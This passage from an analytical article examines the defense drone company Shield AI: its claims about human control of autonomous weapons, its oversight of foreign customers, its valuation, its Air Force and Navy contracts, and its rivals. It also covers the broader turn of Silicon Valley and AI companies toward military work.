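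The military could add more people to check the requests, but then a single person would no longer be making the decisions. Most of the drones could be unarmed scouts, which would leave fewer requests to check. Or the commander could approve attacks in groups, for example by ordering the drones to destroy any tanks in a certain valley during the next hour. A person would still make that decision, but the software would choose each tank, which would make the drones fully autonomous weapons under the usual definition. Tseng's remark in 2026 that the system would help carry out the "commander's intent" could describe this arrangement.

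Jamming makes the problem harder. Hivemind is built to fly without a radio link, and Tseng says that links are jammed on every mission in Ukraine. An armed drone that has lost its link can't receive new permission to strike, so it has to give up the attack or act on an earlier approval. In War on the Rocks, a former official whose Pentagon office rewrote the directive cites such disruption as a reason that AI-enabled weapons are necessary. Carlson wrote in 2023 that Shield AI was working on resistance to jamming and "not on automating lethality", but resistance to jamming makes it much more tempting to automate lethality in an armed aircraft. By 2026 Tseng was saying that Shield AI's tools let two engineers make the AI pilot for a one-way attack drone in under two weeks, a job that had once taken 150 engineers 18 months.

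Tseng may still be sincere. A person can make a real moral decision when launching a weapon, as Carlson did with each Hellfire. But "100% a human decision" suggests that a person will judge each killing, which would be difficult with one commander in charge of a million drones.

The V-BAT avoids the issue differently, because the directive doesn't apply to unarmed aircraft. An unarmed drone can find the target for someone else's missile without counting as a weapon. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* argues that the definition should expand to cover software that selects targets and decides when to strike, regardless of which machine delivers the explosive.

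### Trusting the government

Tseng answers most questions about misuse by saying that the government decides. The State Department governs exports, and he told Masters of Scale that he had never totally disagreed with it. Some customers have different laws and values, he said, but it is better for them to align with the United States, which can influence them over time, than with China, Russia or Iran. He also trusts American forces to use the technology well. For every Predator strike he was involved in, he said, they called off 25 others because of the risk to civilians or doubts about who was in the building. He put the military's record at "1,000 times more wins than mistakes".

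The principle behind this is reasonable. Voters can remove a government but not the president of a drone company, and few people would want arms makers running their own foreign policy. Tseng also has direct experience of the restraint he describes. But his ratios are the impressions of someone who served in the military and now sells to it. The military is also sometimes slow to recognize its mistakes. In August 2021, an American drone strike in Kabul killed ten civilians, seven of them children. America's top general called the strike "righteous", and the Pentagon admitted the error only after journalists had investigated.

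Outsiders can't easily check the review process either. DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023) reported that Pentagon officials repeatedly refused to discuss which weapons had gone through it. In his Senate statement, Tseng treated the Pentagon's rules as an important safeguard but also asked Congress for "appropriate regulatory waivers" for national security AI.

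The bigger difficulty is that much of Shield AI's business is with other governments. Tseng said that about two-thirds of its revenue in the previous year came from abroad. The care the United States takes over its own strikes is no evidence of how those customers behave. The directive applies to the Pentagon, not to foreign armies, and for exports it mainly refers to existing approval procedures. An export license determines who may buy a drone and may include conditions, but someone still has to check whether the buyer follows them.

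Shield AI may not be able to monitor how customers use its technology. In the same interview, the host asked Tseng whether the company checks that its technology serves a "just mission". Tseng said customers "can choose not to share what happens on mission" and have a right to remove information from the data they do share. He said the company wanted the data to improve the product. If a customer used a V-BAT to find targets unlawfully and withheld the records, Shield AI might learn of it only from news reports.

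Tseng said that if a large gap ever opened between the State Department's views and the company's, it was "something we could take a look at", though he didn't expect one. The company now has less room to act on such a disagreement when the customer is American. The Next Web's *Trump signs memo putting 'most advanced AI' into military hands* reports that the Pentagon blacklisted the AI company Anthropic as a supply chain risk after it refused to let its models be used for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance. The White House memorandum of June 2026 directs agencies to ensure that no company can disable an AI system the military depends on. Shield AI can still decline a sale or write its policy on human decisions into a contract, but it couldn't enforce that policy by switching off software that American forces were already using.

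## Shield AI among Anduril, Palantir and the later defense companies

Shield AI is older than Anduril, much younger than Palantir, and smaller than both. Palantir, founded in 2003 with early money from the CIA's venture arm, sells software that combines an organisation's scattered data so that staff can search it and act on it. After Google left Project Maven, Palantir took over much of the work. Its Maven Smart System shows AI-detected objects and other intelligence on a map, and officers use the system to choose targets and assign weapons to them. In 2024 the Pentagon agreed to spend up to $480 million on the system, and a year later it raised the limit to about $1.3 billion, more than 80 times the $15 million Google had expected to get.

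Palmer Luckey, who had sold the virtual reality company Oculus to Facebook, started Anduril in 2017 with several people from Palantir. Their first product was a border surveillance tower. Anduril now makes drones, missiles, small submarines and an uncrewed fighter, all connected by its Lattice software. Shield AI began with software that flies an aircraft and later acquired an aircraft to put it in.

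| | Palantir | Anduril | Shield AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Founded | 2003 | 2017 | 2015 |
| Main products | Data software, including the Maven Smart System | Drones, missiles, towers and Lattice software | Hivemind, V-BAT and X-BAT |
| Main customers | Governments (just over half of revenue) and businesses | American and allied militaries, border agencies | American and allied militaries, US Coast Guard |
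| Revenue | About $4.5 billion (2025) | $1 billion (2024) | About $300 million (2025) |
| Valuation | About $420 billion (stock market, end of 2025) | $30.5 billion (June 2025) | $5.3 billion (March 2025); $28.8 billion (November 2026, conditional) |

The figures in the table are from different dates, so Shield AI's latest valuation isn't directly comparable with Anduril's from the year before. In the first half of 2025, investors valued Anduril at nearly six times as much as Shield AI. All three companies are still small by revenue next to the prime contractors. Lockheed Martin had revenue of about $75 billion in 2025, more than ten times the combined revenue in the table, though its market value was only about a quarter of Palantir's.

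The closest European counterpart is Helsing, founded in Munich in 2021. It also started with software, some of it for other companies' aircraft, and then moved into hardware. It has supplied attack drones to Ukraine and is developing an uncrewed combat jet. Investors reportedly valued it at €12 billion in June 2025, in a round led by the investment company of Spotify founder Daniel Ek. Several bands took their music off Spotify in protest.

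### Shield AI's valuation and revenue

Investors valued Shield AI at $2.3 billion in 2022 and about $2.7 billion in late 2023. The valuation reached $5.3 billion in March 2025, and Mathews reports that another $300 million soon afterwards raised it to $5.6 billion. A year later it was $12.7 billion, including the new investment, according to Bloomberg's *Defense Startup Shield AI Nabs $2 Billion at $12.7 Billion Value* (2026). The investors by then included the private equity firm Advent International, JPMorgan Chase and Blackstone, all much larger than the small venture firms that had backed the founders.

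Shield AI's November 2026 valuation of $28.8 billion is conditional on its purchase of Echodyne, which makes compact radars for spotting drones. Shield AI has agreed to pay $4.8 billion at closing and up to $500 million more if Echodyne meets performance targets. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Shield AI buys radar maker Echodyne for $5.3B at a $28.8B valuation* that Shield AI will receive $2.5 billion in new funding, $500 million of it debt, only if the purchase closes, which it expects in early 2027. Stanciuc also puts the equity Shield AI has raised so far at $5.4 billion, but earlier rounds add up to only about $3.4 billion, so the total seems to include $2 billion the company has not yet received.

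Until now, all of Shield AI's end users have been governments. Gary Steele, who became chief executive in May 2025, described Echodyne as a first step into hardware that the company can also sell to civilians, for example to protect the Super Bowl from drones. The founders once turned down $5 million that would have required them to give up military customers and go commercial. The company is now spending about $5 billion, partly to reach commercial customers, without having to give up its military ones.

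The company has also started calling itself "Shield", using that name in its announcement of the Echodyne deal and on its social media account. Its web address is still shield.ai, and most reporters still write "Shield AI". The change looks like a rebrand, and there is no known announcement of a formal name change.

Revenue has grown much more slowly than the valuation. Shield AI took in about $300 million in 2025, $100 million less than its target. The company blamed the shortfall on an accident during a 2024 test with the Navy. A V-BAT tipped over, and a service member who rushed to catch it grabbed the propeller, which cut off the tips of three fingers. Navy investigators found that the company's preflight briefing did not include enough emergency instructions and that its training for a tip-over had no practical exercises. Shield AI later added a warning label and hands-on training, and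 then a way to launch and land the aircraft without anyone holding it.

The Navy grounded the V-BAT for only two weeks, which alone could hardly have cost the company a quarter of its expected annual revenue. Ryan Tseng said many customers put off buying while the investigation continued. That is plausible, but both the explanation and the revenue figures come from the company. In March 2026, Shield AI told Fortune that the 2025 numbers it had supplied were wrong because they covered a different reporting period, and the magazine corrected its article.

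Sales have since picked up. In a letter to Shield AI staff, *Scaling What Works, Building What’s Next* (2026), Steele wrote that orders and revenue had both doubled in the fiscal year that ended that spring. The company has projected revenue of more than $540 million for 2026. Investors were paying about 24 times that figure in March and had agreed to pay about 53 times by November. Echodyne probably accounts for some of the increase, but subtracting its full $5.3 billion price still leaves a multiple of about 44, so most of the rise reflects what investors expect after 2026.

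Steele aims for $1 billion in annual revenue in 2028, half of it from Hivemind, which brought in about 30% of revenue in the year to March 2025. To reach that share, Shield AI will need other manufacturers to buy the software. By late 2025, eight of the military's 25 main contractors were working with the company, but mostly on demonstrations that brought in little money.

### The Air Force and Navy contracts

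The best test of that plan is the Air Force's Collaborative Combat Aircraft programme, which is buying uncrewed jets to fly alongside crewed fighters. The Air Force wants more than 150 by the end of the decade and about 1,000 eventually. Anduril and General Atomics are building the first two models. A fighter's maker normally supplies its software too, but the Air Force is separately buying the software that flies these missions, so that it can change the aircraft or the software without redesigning the other.

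In February, Shield AI (2026) announced that it would provide mission software for the programme's development work, and Hivemind began flying on Anduril's jet. In June, the company won a production contract that it said would cover several aircraft working together under human supervision (Shield AI, 2026). But the Air Force gave similar six-year contracts to five other companies, including Anduril. According to The Aviationist's *U.S. Air Force Awards CCA Production Contracts* (2026), Shield AI, Anduril and RTX's Collins Aerospace also won money for a faster competition in two six-month phases. The Air Force will choose a main supplier by summer 2027.

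Shield AI is competing with Anduril to supply the software that flies Anduril's own aircraft. Anduril knows the jet better, but the Air Force has a reason to prefer a different software supplier, since it set up the competition to avoid depending on one company for everything. Losing wouldn't shut Shield AI out completely, because the Air Force can license software from any of the six companies over the life of the contracts. Winning would show the other manufacturers that a company can sell flight software without selling the aircraft.

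Shield AI is also trying to sell its own aircraft, the X-BAT. The jet is about half the size of an F-35, uses the same type of engine as an F-16, and takes off standing on its tail, so it doesn't need a runway. The company showed the first full-size prototype in Texas in November 2026. In *Shield AI Reveals First Full-Scale Prototype X-BAT VTOL Fighter Drone*, Greet (2026) expects the jet to compete for the next stage of the Air Force programme against designs from Lockheed Martin, Northrop Grumman and Boeing, which are among the contractors Shield AI hopes will buy Hivemind.

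The Navy put $150 million into the X-BAT jet in October, after a separate $50 million in government funding in August. Shield AI is matching both amounts, bringing the total to $400 million, according to Naval Today's *US Navy allocates $150M to advance X-BAT VTOL fighter* (2026). The company told Bloomberg that making the jet operational would cost about $1 billion (*Shield AI Debuts Plans for New AI-Powered Fighter Jet*, 2025), so the announced money covers about 40%. The Navy's $150 million comes from a Pentagon fund for making equipment suitable for export, which suggests that officials expect allies to buy the jet too.

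None of this is an order for finished aircraft. A prime contractor usually waits for the government to pay for most of a new fighter's development, whereas Steele's letter describes using private capital to build "ahead of demand". If the military never buys the X-BAT, investors will lose a good deal of money, and taxpayers will lose $200 million. In April, Shield AI (2026) announced its latest Navy deal for the V-BAT, which lets it compete with other companies for surveillance work worth up to $800 million, but it may win only a small part of that.

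### Why the money came

People usually attribute the boom in defense startups to Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022, which increased military budgets across Europe and showed how much damage cheap drones could do. Mathews says views of the industry "shifted dramatically" that year. The war also helped Shield AI more directly, because the company could show other buyers that the V-BAT had flown through Russian jamming. By the end of 2025, Steele was claiming new contracts worth hundreds of millions of dollars in Asia, Europe and the Middle East.

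But the timing of Shield AI's rise in value doesn't fit the invasion well. The company's value rose by less than a fifth between 2022 and late 2023, when the war was most shocking, and then grew more than tenfold over the next three years. Rising interest rates had made venture investors cautious about almost everything in 2022 and 2023, so even a small rise may have been a good result. The war also created a market that Shield AI couldn't properly serve until 2024, because the V-BATs it first sent to Ukraine couldn't cope with jamming and the company took about eight months to install Hivemind on them.

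Rivalry with China explains more of what the Pentagon is buying than the war in Ukraine does. When he announced the June contracts, Air Force Secretary Troy Meink spoke of staying ahead of "the pacing challenge", the Pentagon's standard phrase for China. The X-BAT makes most sense in the Pacific, where American aircraft would depend on a few large runways within range of Chinese missiles. Ukraine has made little use of jets like these and relies heavily on drones that cost a few hundred dollars. The Pentagon would probably be spending less on uncrewed fighters if the war in Ukraine were the only influence on it.

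Changes in how the Pentagon buys have also helped. The Defense Innovation Unit opened in 2015. In 2016, Palantir won a lawsuit against the Army for failing to consider commercial products, as the law required, before paying to develop its own. The Navy is funding the X-BAT through an "other transaction" agreement, a flexible contract that avoids many of the normal purchasing rules. Without such changes, Shield AI might never have had a customer. But many of them had been in place for years while most investors stayed away, so they can't explain the sudden rush of investment by themselves.

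Investors eventually saw other people making money from defense companies. Palantir's shares began trading at about $10 in 2020 and were worth nearly $180 at the end of 2025. Anduril's revenue grew from nothing to $1 billion in seven years. The investors who turned the Tsengs away in 2015 had mostly doubted that a defense startup could grow large, and the growth of these companies was better evidence against that view than any argument about patriotism.

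PitchBook, a private-investment data firm, counted $49.1 billion in venture deals for defense technology in 2025, up from $27.2 billion in 2024. Its category includes companies that also sell to civilians, so the total is a better guide to the trend than to the amount invested in weapons. Large investments continued in 2026. Disruptive, one of the firms leading Shield AI's new round, closed a $10 billion fund in October for big stakes in AI and defense companies. Some of the enthusiasm is for AI in general, and Shield AI attracts both AI and defense investors because it sells AI pilots to air forces.

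War and rivalry with China gave the startups more customers. But investors' hope of finding another Palantir is probably a better explanation for why Shield AI's valuation, relative to its expected revenue, roughly doubled in eight months. That hope could disappear much faster than the demand for drones.

### Google and Anthropic

The large technology companies loosened their public rules on military work during the same years. OpenAI removed its blanket ban on military use in January 2024. In February 2025, Google dropped the weapons ban and surveillance pledge it had adopted in 2018. Two of its executives wrote that democracies should lead in developing AI and that companies and governments that share their values should work together on national security.

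In spring 2026, more than 600 Google employees signed a letter asking Sundar Pichai to refuse classified military work. Google made its agreement with the Pentagon anyway. Employees had been able to find out what Maven was for in 2018, but classified work is harder to protest in detail because most of them aren't allowed to know how the military uses the models.

Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, wanted military business but ended up in a dispute with the Pentagon. In July 2025 it signed a contract worth up to $200 million, as did Google, OpenAI and xAI. Early in 2026, the Pentagon insisted on the right to use the models for any lawful purpose, but Anthropic refused to allow their use for fully autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. Pentagon officials said they had no plans for either but wouldn't let a supplier set the limits. They declared Anthropic a supply chain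 risk, and the company sued.

Anthropic's position on autonomous weapons was close to the one Brandon Tseng says everyone already agrees on, but Anthropic wanted it in the contract, while Tseng trusts the government to keep to it. Leaving decisions about war to elected governments is reasonable, but a company that won't sell its product for a particular use is not giving the military orders. The government could have bought from another company without punishing Anthropic.

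### Whether Silicon Valley turned

Roberto González, an anthropologist at San José State University, gives good reasons to doubt the usual story that Silicon Valley refused military work between 2018 and 2022 and then turned toward it. In *How Big Tech and Silicon Valley Are Transforming the Military-Industrial Complex*, a 2024 paper for Brown University's Costs of War project, he found that the five largest military and intelligence contracts with major technology companies in those years had combined limits of at least $53 billion.

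Those limits are higher than the amounts actually paid. Microsoft's agreement to supply the Army with augmented-reality headsets could have been worth almost $22 billion, but soldiers complained that early versions made them feel sick, and the Army spent far less. Anduril took over the programme in 2025. Even so, a company that signs a contract of that size is willing to work with the military. In December 2022, Google won a share of a Pentagon cloud computing contract worth up to $9 billion, just over two years before it dropped its weapons pledge.

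The investor Elad Gil has also argued that the Valley's military work is nothing new. He has a financial interest in the argument, because he has invested in Anduril, and defense startups look less controversial if they are continuing a tradition. González, who criticizes the military's ties to technology companies, agrees with Gil about the history but not about whether it is good. The Valley's early history supports their shared claim, since in the early 1960s the military and the space programme bought nearly all the integrated circuits that its first chip companies made.

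"Turn" is mostly wrong as a description of contracts, because the large companies kept selling to the Pentagon throughout, but their work moved closer to combat. Supplying AI models for classified operations is different from renting out computing power for payroll and logistics, even if companies record both as government revenue.

Venture funding did turn toward defense. Peter Levine of Andreessen Horowitz, who led Shield AI's 2017 round, says it was "really, really uncommon, if non-existent" then for venture firms to back companies built mainly for the Defense Department. He benefits from being remembered as an early investor, but the funding figures support his account. Shield AI's founders struggled to raise $800,000 in 2016, and ten years later the company was raising $2.5 billion to help buy another company.

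Attitudes are harder to measure, but executives have certainly become more open about military work. In June 2025, the Army Reserve made four senior technology figures lieutenant colonels, including Meta's chief technology officer and OpenAI's chief product officer, which would have been hard to imagine at Google in 2018. Steele treats defense almost as an ordinary business. When Mathews asked about disputed missions in Ukraine and off Venezuela, he replied that the company spends "no time talking about the politics of particular missions". Ordinary engineers may have changed their minds less, since there may not have been much hostility to begin with. In the 2020 survey by Aiken and colleagues, fewer than a quarter were negative about Pentagon-funded AI work.

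The clearest loss has been employees' power. In 2018, protesting employees got Google to give up Maven. In April 2024, Google fired about 50 employees after sit-ins against Nimbus, a cloud contract with the Israeli government, and kept the contract. The 2026 letter didn't stop the agreement, and it drew far fewer signatures than the Maven letter even though Alphabet's staff had more than doubled to roughly 190,000. By then, an employee who objected to military work had less reason than in 2018 to hope to change Google's policy, and the more realistic choice was whether to stay.
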